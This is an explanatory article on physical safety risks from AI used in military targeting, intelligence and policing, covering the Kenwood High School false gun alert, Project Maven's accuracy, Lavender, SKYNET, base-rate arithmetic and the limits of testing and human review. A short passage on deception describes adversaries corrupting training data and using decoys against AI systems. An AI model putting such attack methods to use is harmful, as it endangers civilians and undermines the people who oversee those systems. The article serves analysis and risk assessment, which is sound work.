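# Physical safety risks from AI used in defence, intelligence and law enforcement decisions

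## What is a physical safety risk in defence, intelligence and police use of AI?

Armed forces, intelligence agencies and police use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort camera footage, intercepted calls and other records, and to flag people, objects or places that may require action. Some weapons use it to find and attack a target without waiting for an operator. A physical safety risk here is the possibility that an AI output leads to death, injury or property damage that the agency did not intend.

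On 20 October 2025, an AI alert led to armed police being sent to a group of teenagers outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Software that scans the school's cameras for firearms flagged a 16-year-old holding a bag of Doritos at 7:04 pm. Safety staff reviewed the images and cancelled the alert by 7:06, according to the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025). The principal reported it to a police officer anyway, and the first patrol arrived at 7:23. According to the students' lawsuit, as recounted in Simpson's *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (2026), officers with drawn guns handcuffed the boy and three friends, searched them and found no weapon. One officer thanked them for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem."

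In October 2024, section 4.2(c) of the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, directed agency heads to monitor, assess and reduce the risks of their own AI use. Those risks may arise when an agency relies on AI outputs to "inform, influence, decide, or execute" its own decisions and actions in defence, intelligence or law enforcement. The first risk listed is to physical safety: AI use "may pose unintended risks to human life or property." President Trump rescinded NSM-25 in June 2026 through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), but the 2024 definition is still a clear statement of the problem.

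The definition gives reliance on an AI output as much weight as error, because a wrong output hurts nobody if everyone ignores it. At Kenwood, staff had already corrected the error when the police set out, but harm still resulted because someone relied on the uncorrected version.

The list names eight more risks after physical safety. Loss of privacy and unlawful discrimination are different kinds of harm. Several of the others are better understood as causes of physical harm: operators who do not know a system's limits, staff who rely on it too much, software used on data unlike its training data, and enemies who tamper with it. An agency working through the list item by item could easily record a death under one heading and its cause under another.

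### What "unintended" leaves out

Soldiers and police officers also kill and injure people on purpose, sometimes lawfully. A soldier may attack an enemy fighter, and a police officer may shoot a gunman to save a life. The definition excludes this lawful harm, whether or not AI was used. It also excludes harm done by an officer who uses an AI system to act on a personal grudge.

The harder cases are in war. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) points out in its *Frequently asked questions* that the ordinary rules on the use of force also apply to AI. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, take precautions and respect proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage. A commander may therefore lawfully bomb an arms depot knowing that the blast will probably kill a civilian watchman. Now suppose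 that software counted one person in the depot, but there were ten and all of them died. The commander had accepted one death, but the other nine were unintended, even though the bomb landed where the crew aimed it.

Similarly, a strike based on mistaken identity is an unintended engagement, which means an attack on someone the commander did not mean to attack. If a system wrongly matches a taxi driver to a wanted fighter, the commander who approves the strike means to hit the man in the taxi, but only because the commander believes he is the fighter.

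Unintended harm can be lawful or unlawful, so whether harm occurred and whether anyone broke the law are separate questions. The Banner reported that after the Kenwood stop, county police said officers had "responded appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time." The students' lawsuit disputes that. Even if the police are right, four teenagers knelt at gunpoint because of a false alert, and an assessment of the system's safety has to count that regardless of who was at fault. In war, the ICRC holds that the legal duty to judge whether an attack is lawful stays with the people who plan, decide on or carry it out, and that they remain accountable for that judgement, though it accepts that well-designed software may help them spare civilians.

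### Four degrees of reliance

The terms in "inform, influence, decide, or execute" run from light to heavy reliance on AI. On a plain reading, an output informs a decision when it is one of several things a person weighs. It influences the decision when it pushes that person towards one answer, for instance through a score or a ranking. It decides when it settles the matter, even if somebody still signs a form. It executes when the software also starts the action. The invented examples below show the difference.

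| | A strike | An intelligence assessment | A police stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Software marks vehicles in drone footage, and an officer works out whose they are | Software translates an intercepted call, and an analyst reads it beside other reports | A camera system shows a dispatcher an object that might be a gun |
| Influence | Software ranks buildings as targets, and the commander starts at the top | Software scores a caller as a likely fighter, and the analyst leans that way | A high match score tips an officer towards stopping a driver |
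| Decide | The commander approves every building above a set score | Software discards calls below a set score, so no analyst reads them | Officers stop every car that the software matches to a wanted list |
| Execute | A drone picks out a radar and dives on it | Software sends its warning straight to units in the field | Software sends a patrol without asking a dispatcher |

The same system can fit different rows depending on how people use it. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes Lavender, an Israeli military system that gives each person in a database a risk score. It draws on patterns of phone calls and messages, social media connections and frequent changes of address, and it flags the people with the highest scores for possible lethal action. A companion system, Gospel, does similar work for buildings, bridges and tunnels. Israel maintains that a human operator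 must always approve a strike, which would make these outputs an influence on the decision. If the operator adds nothing to the score, the output in effect determines the decision. The software is the same in both cases, but the operator's time, information and orders differ.

The US military's targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, let about twenty people match a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand in the 2003 Iraq war, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of how military cadets and the public respond to AI advice. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used the platform to put information before senior commanders in minutes rather than hours or days. This speed doesn't prove that decisions are wrong, but it leaves commanders less time to treat an output as one piece of evidence among several.

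An AI error in intelligence work can lead to physical harm when someone acts on the resulting assessment. Wood and colleagues give the example of software that analyses intercepted speech. If it is poorly trained, it may flag a harmless phrase in a local dialect as suspicious. An analyst may copy that error into an assessment, and a targeting officer may later take the assessment as fact. Wood and colleagues note that an intelligence tool and a targeting tool can make exactly the same mistake, and the stakes differ only because people use the outputs for different things.

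### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Most of the table describes decision support systems, which is software that informs or recommends a decision that a person then makes. Militaries have had these systems since the 1970s. They have many uses, which the ICRC says include decisions about whom or what to attack, and about whom to detain and for how long. The drone that dives on a radar is an autonomous weapon system, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once activated. Such a weapon need not contain AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons.

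*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, compares how the two kinds of system cause unintended harm. An autonomous weapon can attack immediately after a false identification, whereas a decision support system causes harm only if a person acts on the false identification. The need for a person to act is the main reason to expect decision support systems to be safer.

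Having a person between an AI system's output and the use of force is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Decision-support systems can be used at almost every stage before and after an attack, while autonomous weapons operate only at the moment of attack, so one wrong database entry may affect many later decisions. The person may also become what Blanchard and Bruun call a "passive approver" through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it.

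Some equipment is a borderline case. Ukrainian firms sell modules that do little while a pilot is flying the drone, but if jamming cuts the radio link, they keep the drone on course to its target and finish the attack without the pilot.

### From data to action

Military doctrines divide targeting in different ways, but the work usually goes through the same steps. Drones, satellites and intercepts collect data. Analysts and software process it by detecting vehicles, translating speech and linking records. This produces a target nomination, which is a proposal to attack a person, object or place. A commander considers whether the attack is lawful and worthwhile and which weapon suits it, then approves or rejects the nomination. A crew or a weapon carries out the attack. Afterwards, staff review what the attack hit and achieved, and whether to strike again.

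A wrong output can enter at any of these points, and the later steps do not necessarily catch it. Hours or days may pass between approval and attack, and a correct nomination can become wrong in that time if the fighters leave a house and a family moves back in. If a faulty review records dead civilians as fighters, the staff who plan the next strike will trust the method that selected those targets. Blanchard and Bruun add that in practice the phases overlap and return to earlier ones, and that a decision to use force can begin well before the mission, even when goals are being set.

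Police work follows much the same sequence under other names. Cameras, number-plate readers and emergency calls supply the data. An alert pointing to a face, a car or an object takes the place of a target nomination. A supervisor or trained reviewer validates the alert, a dispatcher sends officers, and the officers stop, search or arrest someone. The force itself, an inspector or a court may review what happened.

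Baltimore County had all of these steps. Its software monitored more than 7,000 cameras. Staff at the vendor, Omnilert, checked the alert and passed it on (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*), and school safety officials then cancelled it. Under the rules, the response should have ended there. But the system also sent alerts to principals, for awareness only, and the Kenwood principal's call reached the police without going through the reviewers. The software had flagged a possible firearm in an image, but by then the officers were responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon."

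### Wrong outputs and the people they harm

A false positive is a person or thing that the system flags but should not have, and a false negative is one that it should have flagged but did not. There is a trade-off between the two. Gun-detection software of this type raises an alert only when its estimate of the threat passes a set threshold. If the operator lowers the threshold, the software will miss fewer guns but flag more telephones, umbrellas and crisp packets.

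A system can therefore work as designed and still be wrong. Government Technology reported that Omnilert called the Kenwood alert a "false positive" and maintained in the same statement that the system had responded as it should. Both can be true, because designers who want to miss very few guns accept some false alarms and rely on people to catch them. Safety then depends on those people as much as on the software.

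Which errors endanger civilians also depends on what the system is looking for. False positives are the danger when software searches for fighters, but if it checks a building for civilians before a strike, the danger is a false negative, because the crew is cleared to fire when the software detects no one.

Civilians are most obviously at risk in war, either because a system misidentifies them as fighters or because they are near a correctly identified target. Bystanders to a police operation can similarly be hurt in a chase or hit by a stray shot. Suspects can also be harmed unintentionally, even when the police have the right person. For example, a man wanted for a minor theft is in far more danger if software wrongly reports that he is armed.

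People left unprotected when an AI system misses a threat are easier to overlook as victims, because no police or military force was used against them. In January 2025 a student shot dead a 16-year-old girl at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. The school also used Omnilert's software. Matthews reports that an injured student has sued Omnilert and the firm that installed the system. The student alleges that the system was running but failed to detect the handgun before the first shot. No court has established this. If the allegation is true, the failure was a false negative, and the harm came from the lack of an alarm.

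An agency's own personnel are at risk both when software misses a threat and when it reports one that isn't there. A patrol can drive into an ambush that the software missed, or come under fire from its own side because the software marked its vehicles as hostile. Police officers who race to a false report of a gun may crash on the way, or shoot one another in the confusion.

The definition should also include damage to property, which can injure people later. For example, if an AI system wrongly recommends a power station as a target and a strike hits it at night, when it is empty, the first deaths may be in a hospital that has lost electricity.

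## Why do these systems give wrong outputs?

Most of the public evidence about errors in military image recognition comes from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing surveillance data with AI. By 2017, US drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. In one example, five people stared at a screen all day and still missed a lot, according to *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), an interview with Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the programme. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, proposed using computer vision, software that picks out objects in images. A start-up charged $120,000 for a demonstration model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026). The deputy defence secretary approved the project in April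 2017.

Within the year the software was running on drone video from Somalia, Iraq and Syria. It later fed into the Maven Smart System. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that the system has more than 100,000 users, about twice as many as in January. The Pentagon credits the system with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war against Iran. With such heavy use, even a rare fault can affect many decisions.

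### Out-of-date and wrong records

Software that draws on a database repeats the database's errors. A record describes a person or place as it was when someone entered it, and becomes wrong if nobody updates it after, for example, a barracks becomes a clinic or a driver gets a stolen car back. The software can then match the record correctly and still give a wrong output. Police may stop the car's owner at gunpoint because the number plate is still on the stolen list.

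When one system copies a record from another, the copy may carry the date of the transfer, so a five-year-old record can look new. Better image recognition does not fix this. Recent records can also be out of date. The Kenwood principal acted on an alert that staff had cancelled minutes before.

### Conditions unlike the training data

Developers train an image detector on pictures in which people have marked the objects, adjusting the model until its output agrees with those marks. The model learns any pattern that helps it match them, including some that hold only in those pictures, such as the contrast between a dark tank and pale sand. The detector can then fail when the terrain, weather or camera changes, or when an enemy uses camouflage to remove the contrast. Engineers call this brittleness, and Puscas's study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, *AI and International Security*,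 lists it among the safety risks inherent in the technology.

Maven's published results vary widely with the conditions. The earliest figure dates from a week after the software was first used in combat. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* credits it to Defense One. Manson gave The Wire China figures for the Philippines and Ukraine, and the Kyiv Independent reported a comparison of Maven with soldiers that Bloomberg had published.

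| Conditions | Published result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East, December 2017 | About 80% accuracy for people, vehicles and types of building | Trajectory Magazine |
| Somalia, early use | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Philippines, after training for desert | 30% accuracy or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, 2022, before retraining | Detection scores of 10–30% | The Wire China |
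| Tanks, various kinds of imagery, 2024 | About 60%, against 84% for soldiers | Kyiv Independent |
| Tanks in snow, 2024 | 30% | Kyiv Independent |

These sources rarely define accuracy, so the figures in each row may not measure the same thing. Suppose 100 vehicles cross a desert, and the software marks 80 of them along with 120 rocks and shadows. It has found 80% of the vehicles, but 60% of its marks are wrong. The first two rows could therefore describe equally good software.

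These systems can also fail on familiar terrain. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that developers first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, yet most detections there were still wrong. Early on, the software processed each frame of video separately, so its marks flickered on and off as it found an object in one frame and missed it in the next. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson explains that the software also marked so much that the analysts soon stopped using it.

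In Ukraine, the Maven team gathered satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and had its suppliers retrain the models. The models' scores recovered, but that took time, and commanders most want fast results in the opening days of a war.

The soldiers scored higher than Maven, 84% to 60%, but Maven's supporters argue that software can search far more ground than people can and pass what it finds to a person for checking. Finding 60% of the tanks in a province may indeed be worth more than finding 84% of those in one valley. However, a wider search also produces more false detections for somebody to check.

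All these figures describe 2024 or earlier, and no newer ones appear to be public. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) runs Maven's image analysis. Its web page, *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, lists accuracy that meets or exceeds human performance among the programme's achievements, but gives no number. Whitworth (2025), the agency's director, reported in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* that the models' processing delay had fallen by 80% in a year and that the agency had accredited two models, one of them for Maven, but he gave no error rate.

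Manson's account of more recent work at sea suggests that difficult conditions still cause errors. Since 2023 the Pentagon has collected a huge stock of images of Chinese ships, and the software can recognise a Chinese destroyer. But a drop of spray on a drone boat's only lens can make it lose track of a ship. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy "is not where anyone would want it to be."

### Labels that stand in for something else

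Some errors start with the people who label the training images. Maven's first labellers were volunteers from the armed services. Their work was inconsistent, and some got so frustrated that they wrote expletives on the images. A model trained on bad labels learns to reproduce the errors. NGA now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone, though Manson says problems remain.

Careful labelling doesn't help when the trait being labelled can't be observed. A camera can show a man visiting a house, but not that he belongs to an armed group. Developers who want software to find members must train it on something observable, such as the calls and contacts that Lavender uses to score people in Gaza. Their examples of "members" are people the agency already believes to be members. The resulting model finds people who behave like past suspects, and these may include relatives and shopkeepers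 who call the same numbers. Testing the model against the same list of suspects would not reveal the mistake.

The US strikes on boats in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific raise this difficulty too, although nobody has confirmed that AI helped to pick the targets. US Southern Command says that everyone it has killed was a member of a designated terrorist organisation, carrying illicit goods along known trafficking routes. The newsletter post *Why won't the Pentagon say if it's using AI to blow up…*, by theiceman, counts 221 dead and points out that the command has published neither names nor evidence. Aircraft can observe a boat's route but not whether its crew belong to a terrorist organisation. When the Coast Guard boards a suspect boat instead, it finds out whether the boat is carrying cocaine.

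### Confidence scores and thresholds

Many systems attach a score to each output, and users naturally read 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right. That reading is correct only if the system is well calibrated, which means that nine in ten of the outputs scored 0.9 are true, and likewise for every other score:

P(correct | score = s) = s

Training doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence scores match how often it is right. A model might give a score of 0.9 to 200 objects it labels as rocket launchers when only 120 of them are, so it is right 60% of the time, not 90%. This match between scores and accuracy, called calibration, can also fail when conditions change. Scores that engineers checked in the desert may be unreliable in snow, and image models often give high scores to pictures unlike any in their training data.

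Lowering the threshold for reporting a result is the quickest way to get more results. Suppose an intelligence unit has 50 names with scores above 0.9 and its commander wants 200. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 supplies the other 150. Even if the scores are perfectly calibrated, between 10% and 30% of the added names, or 15 to 45 people, are wrong. Unless the list shows the scores, the new names look just like the old ones. Units are under pressure to produce this kind of volume. Whitworth said that Army leaders wanted units to choose or dismiss a thousand targets in an hour.

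A lower standard of certainty is sometimes defensible. People in the US military argued to Manson that a miss at sea hits water rather than civilians, as it would in a city. In a war with China, they might therefore accept software that detects ships without identifying them, provided that civilian vessels had had time to leave the area. But the software couldn't confirm that those vessels had left, because it can't tell one ship from another.

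### Records joined by mistake

The Maven Smart System takes in about 179 data feeds, according to Bateman and Manson, and joining records is clearly useful. Kraus recounts that in Afghanistan in 2011, an earlier system built by Palantir, the company behind Maven, showed that US forces had raided a single location at least 20 times.

Software that joins records must work out which ones concern the same person or place. It usually compares names, birth dates, phone numbers or coordinates, any of which can mislead. An Arabic name has several English spellings, a family may share one phone, and two US states can issue the same plate number. A wrong join gives an innocent person somebody else's history. Every record in the merged file may be accurate, so an analyst who checks them one by one won't find the error.

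Face recognition similarly links a photograph to a person. Clearview AI, which claims to have collected 2 billion images from Russian social media, has offered its software to Ukraine, but Wood and colleagues describe the system's overall reliability as unclear. Software can also go wrong when matching each object in an image to a point on the map. Whitworth says in GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis* that "you can detect all you want", but there is a problem if you don't know precisely where the object is.

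The chance of an error grows with each link a system makes between pieces of data. Suppose a file links a voice to a phone, the phone to a name and the name to a house, and each link has an independent 95% chance of being right. The chance that all three are right is about 86% (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), so about one file in seven has at least one wrong link.

### Deception

Enemies also cause errors on purpose. Puscas distinguishes these attacks from the technology's own limitations and notes that the attacks can disrupt both how a system learns and how it acts. An attacker might, for example, corrupt the training data, or use decoys and false signals once the system is in the field. Armies have long used dummy tanks, but a trick that works on one copy of an AI model will probably work on every copy until someone retrains it.

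Deceiving these systems can cause civilian deaths as well as wasted ammunition. A fighter who suspects that software is tracking his phone can give it to someone else. The software will keep tracking the phone, so a strike meant for the fighter could kill a civilian instead.

### What the output leaves out

A missing fact can be as dangerous as a false one. If a system shows a building as a barracks but not that the record is ten years old, the user has little reason to check. If it correctly marks an arms store but not the clinic beside it, the commander weighs the attack as though the clinic did not exist. In 2026 a strike on a base in Minab, Iran, hit the adjoining primary school and killed an estimated 175 people. Whatever part AI played in it, the strike shows how many lives can depend on such a fact.

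Object detectors are designed to mark only the kinds of object on their list, so a detector for tanks and trucks does not mark a school. On the screen, the school looks the same as a building that the software has checked for tanks and found empty. A display could remove this ambiguity by showing "none found" and "not checked" differently. Ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal this problem because they score only the objects on the list.

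In Ukraine, Maven's models could not distinguish an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they could not show whether an earlier strike had worked. A crew that relied on them might attack a wreck a second time, after rescuers had reached it. Even when a detection is correct, the way a display marks it can hide information. Maven's developers had to decide whether to draw a box around a person or cover the person with a blob. According to Hendrix's interview with Manson, the blob could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder.

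### When the output answers a different question

Manson also described to Hendrix a 2001 accident that did not involve AI. US forces in Afghanistan were calling in a strike when their targeting device's battery ran out. When the device came back on, it reset the coordinates to its own position. Its users took these for the enemy's coordinates, and the missile hit the Americans.

Object detection can cause the same confusion. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, Syria. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, according to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026). The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. Barakat said they were farm labourers on their way home from an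 olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

Maven correctly detected Barakat's vehicle, but the commander needed to know who was in it, which a vehicle detector cannot establish. In an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, Whitworth called telling combatants from noncombatants "distinction" and said it was difficult. Maven's published figures measure the easier task of recognising objects, and a detector that scored 100% on that task would still have marked the vehicle.

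## How many of the people and objects flagged are flagged wrongly?

The share of a system's flags that are wrong depends on both its accuracy and the base rate, which is the share of true cases in the group it examines. If true cases are rare, most of the flags can be wrong even when the system is very accurate.

### The precision formula

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. To calculate it, let p be the base rate, s the detection rate (the share of true cases that the system flags) and f the false-positive rate (the share of all other cases that it flags). If the system examines N people, N·p of them are true cases, and it flags s·N·p of those. It also flags f·N·(1 − p) of the others. Dividing the true flags by all the flags removes N:

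precision = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

Suppose an agency screens one million people to find members of an armed group, and 1,000 of them are members. The software flags 90% of the members and 1% of everyone else. That makes 900 true flags and 9,990 false ones, so about 92% of the people flagged are not members (a precision of about 8%), even though the software was right about 99% of the people outside the group.

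Even if the software found all 1,000 members, precision would rise only to 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would reduce the false flags to 999 and raise precision to about 47%. When true cases are this rare, the false-positive rate must be about as low as the base rate for half the flags to be right.

An "error rate" can therefore mean the share of non-members who are wrongly flagged or the share of flags that are wrong. In the example, the first is 1% and the second is 92%. Lavender's reported 10% error rate is the share of the people it flagged who were flagged wrongly.

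Precision also changes when the same software searches a different area. Suppose a detector with the same error rates looks for rocket launchers near a front line, where 100 of 10,000 vehicles are launchers. It flags 90 launchers and 99 other vehicles, so nearly half its flags are right. If the commander has it search a whole province instead, where 100 of a million vehicles are launchers, it flags 90 launchers and about 10,000 other vehicles, and precision drops below 1% even though the error rates haven't changed. Maven's supporters value it for this kind of wide search.

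A second check can remove most of the wrongly flagged people if its errors are independent of the first system's. Suppose another system with the same error rates examined the 10,890 people flagged in the first example. It would keep 810 members and about 100 others, for a precision of 89%. But two systems that both rely on phone records tend to make the same mistakes, and if their errors coincide completely, the second check removes nobody.

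The European Union screens air passengers' booking records for possible terrorists and serious criminals. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Medlar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the system would wrongly flag about 500,000 passengers a year even if it were 99.9% accurate. EU law requires a person to check each match before the authorities act on it. The system's real accuracy is secret, so outsiders can't calculate how many matches are wrong.

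### More data can mean more coincidences

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) shows why requiring many suspicious signs at once can fail to prevent false flags. In its example, a system compares 1,000 facts about each person, such as places visited and payments made, with suspicious patterns. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching on each fact. The chance of matching on 15 facts chosen in advance is about 3 in 10³⁵, which is effectively zero.

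However, a system may flag anyone who matches on any 15 of the 1,000 facts. The average innocent person matches on five by chance, and about one in 4,400 will match on 15 or more. In a city of a million innocent people, that is about 226 false flags. If the agency increases the number of facts to 2,000 and leaves the threshold at 15, the average innocent person matches on ten, and the number of false flags rises to about 83,000.

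This calculation treats the facts as independent. Pollanen finds that correlations between them make such systems even more fragile. For example, the job of a night porter at a hotel where suspects stay is enough to produce a match on location, travel times and perhaps phone contacts.

### Moving the threshold

The table shows the trade-off between false positives and false negatives at three thresholds. It uses the same million people and 1,000 members, with invented error rates.

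| Threshold | Members flagged | Members missed | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (s = 97%, f = 5%) | 970 | 30 | 49,950 | 2% |
| Middle (s = 90%, f = 1%) | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8% |
| High (s = 50%, f = 0.02%) | 500 | 500 | 200 | 71% |

An agency that advertises both the 97% detection rate in the first row and the 71% precision in the last is combining results from two settings that it can't use at the same time. Only better software or better data can improve both detection and precision.

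US agencies have long faced this choice when they use polygraphs to look for spies among their staff. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) explains that a low threshold may stall the careers of many loyal employees or use up investigators' time. Stephen Fienberg, the statistician who chaired the panel behind the book, told IT World Canada that if the threshold is too high, "too many deceptive people will be labelled as truthful."

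How much precision an agency needs depends on what it does with a flag. *How to Not Catch Terrorists* (Schneier, 2007) compares the search for terrorists with the detection of credit card fraud, where a false alarm leads only to a phone call to the cardholder. A precision of 8% may be good enough for choosing whose file an analyst reads next, because the share of members on the list in the first example is about 80 times their share of the population it came from. But if soldiers raided every home on the list, they would break into about eleven wrong homes for each right one.

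### SKYNET

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, faced the base-rate problem with a programme called SKYNET. NSA's *SKYNET* (2015) is a set of slides on the programme from June 2012, which Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept (2015) published.

The analysts were looking for couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. They had the phones of a few known couriers and wanted to find others that behaved similarly. The software scored about 55 million "selectors" (identifiers such as phone numbers) that had appeared in Pakistan and had stayed within Pakistan and Afghanistan. The software used 80 measurements of each selector, including how many phone masts it connected to and how many calls it received.

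The analysts had seven pairs of phone and SIM numbers from known couriers for training and testing. They held back one pair at a time, trained the software on the other six, and tested whether it could pick out the held-back pair from among 100,000 randomly chosen selectors. They assumed that none of the 100,000 belonged to a courier. The best method was a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees. When its threshold was set to miss half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18% of the random selectors.

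The analysts then searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" to find more training examples. After they added these, the false-positive rate fell to 0.008%. *Forecasting in the light of Big Data* (2017) says that this rate would be exceptionally good for a spam filter, but that identifying terrorists is a completely different problem.

A rate of 0.008% applied to 55 million selectors gives 4,400 false flags, and a rate of 0.18% gives 99,000. The slides don't include an estimate of how many couriers there were, so nobody can calculate from them what share of the flags were right. If there were 1,000 couriers, the better version would find 500 of them, and about 10% of its flags would be right. If there were 100, about 1% of its flags would be right.

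These totals assume that the NSA flagged every selector above the test threshold, and there is no evidence that it did. The slides focus instead on the 500 selectors with the highest scores. The NSA had already "tasked" 21 of them, meaning it had chosen them for surveillance. Random selection would have produced fewer than one, so the scores were informative. But a person under surveillance isn't necessarily a courier, and the slides don't show who most of the other 479 were.

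Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told SC Magazine that random forests are a good method, but that the NSA's training data set was too small and unrepresentative and its validation was inadequate. Jim Treinen of the security firm ProtectWise said that so little training data could make the results too optimistic.

Software that finds four couriers out of seven could have a true detection rate between about 18% and 90%. The false-positive rate of 0.008% amounts to eight selectors out of 100,000. The analysts also kept only the extra training examples with "interesting" travel patterns, so software trained on them would learn to look for such patterns whether or not most couriers travel that way.

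Error rates also depended on the comparison group. An earlier, simpler method had error rates of 10–20% in initial experiments, but it did "much worse" when the analysts compared the couriers only with selectors that had stayed in Pakistan and Afghanistan and didn't belong to the US or its closest intelligence allies. This was the group SKYNET had to search.

One slide names the highest-scoring traveller between Peshawar and Lahore as probably Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. It calls him a member of al-Qaeda, which he "absolutely" denied to The Intercept. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden and other al-Qaeda leaders, so his movements may well have resembled a courier's, and the software may have been correct to match them. But it could not show whether he made the journeys as a journalist or as a militant. He was already on a US terrorism watch list, so the software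 did not create the government's suspicion of him.

How the NSA used the scores is unknown, and the agency declined to answer The Intercept's questions about this. A second presentation among The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) documents lists the courier models alongside many other tools, such as searches for people who often swap handsets. It also includes a "human in the loop" who evaluates the reports and sets priorities. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* says officials probably didn't choose targets from SKYNET alone, and more likely used such analysis as one source among several. Officials would also have good reason to follow a courier rather than kill him, since he might lead them to his superiors. But former NSA director Michael Hayden said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of calls and locations rather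 than what was said in the calls. No public evidence connects a SKYNET score to a particular death.

### Why testing rarely settles the matter

An agency could try to replace such guesses with a large test. Suppose the system makes no errors in n independent trials. Its true error rate, r, may still be above zero, because a faulty system can have a lucky run. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of r at which a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

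(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without an error, the error rate could still be as high as 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, an agency needs about 30,000 trials without an error, or about 47,000 if one error occurs.

A drone camera recording 30 frames a second produces 30,000 test images in 17 minutes, but those images are not independent trials. They show the same ground in the same light, so software that gets one frame right will probably get the next one right too. If the agency takes 300 frames from each of 100 flights, and the software's errors depend entirely on the conditions of the flight, the 30,000 images amount to about 100 independent trials. A perfect score would then show only that the software fails on fewer than about 3% of flights.

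Correlated errors also matter once the system is in use. A system that examines 10,000 objects a day and averages one error in 10,000 could make one error a day, which its users might expect and could probably investigate. It could also make no errors for 99 days and then 100 on the first day of snow, in which case a test on clear days would have found no errors.

Even a large, varied test measures the error rate only for the software and conditions tested, and that rate may no longer apply once either changes. The base rate can also change. If most fighters leave a town and its residents stay, precision falls even if the detection rate and the false-positive rate stay the same.

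Software that looks for people is also hard to test because testers must already know the right answers. They can park a real tank in a field to test software that looks for tanks, but they can't assemble 30,000 people and be certain which of them belong to a secret organisation. The NSA assumed that its 100,000 random selectors were innocent. This was reasonable if couriers were very rare, but any real courier flagged among them would have counted as a false positive.

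### Why the results of strikes don't settle it either

Police who act on a gun alert usually learn within minutes whether there was a gun. Armed forces often find it much harder to learn whether the target of a strike was flagged correctly. The site may be in enemy territory or under rubble, and the people who could explain what they were doing there may be dead. A drone crew can confirm that the missile hit the building without learning who was inside.

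The number of errors counted depends on how the attacker classifies people it can't identify. Suppose strikes kill 100 people, and investigators establish that ten were fighters and five were civilians. Counting the other 85 as fighters puts the civilian share of deaths at 5%, while counting them as civilians puts it at 90%. Both figures are consistent with the investigators' findings.

This problem also arises with real figures. US records classified the vast majority of people killed in drone strikes as "unknown", according to Just Security. In 2015, the blog emptywheel criticised the US intelligence agencies for failing to account properly for the unidentified "military aged males" killed by drones. An estimated 2,438 to 3,942 people, including 416 to 959 civilians, died in 413 US drone strikes in Pakistan between June 2004 and February 2015. These figures cover the whole campaign, regardless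 of the intelligence used for each strike, so they can't be used as an error rate for SKYNET or any other software.

Just Security also argues that the US put far more resources into identifying targets than into verifying who was a civilian. An agency that rarely looks for its mistakes will record few of them. Maven's detection near Barisha led to an attack that was wrongful according to Barakat, the survivor, but not according to the US military.

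Missed targets are even harder to count. An agency may investigate some of the people its software flags, but it has little reason to investigate the millions it doesn't. If an unflagged fighter later attacks a patrol, the agency may eventually identify him and count one false negative. The other missed fighters have low scores in the database, like everyone else who wasn't flagged.

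## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Agencies can rarely measure how often their software is wrong, so they rely on people to check its outputs. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, wrote in a March 2026 post that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

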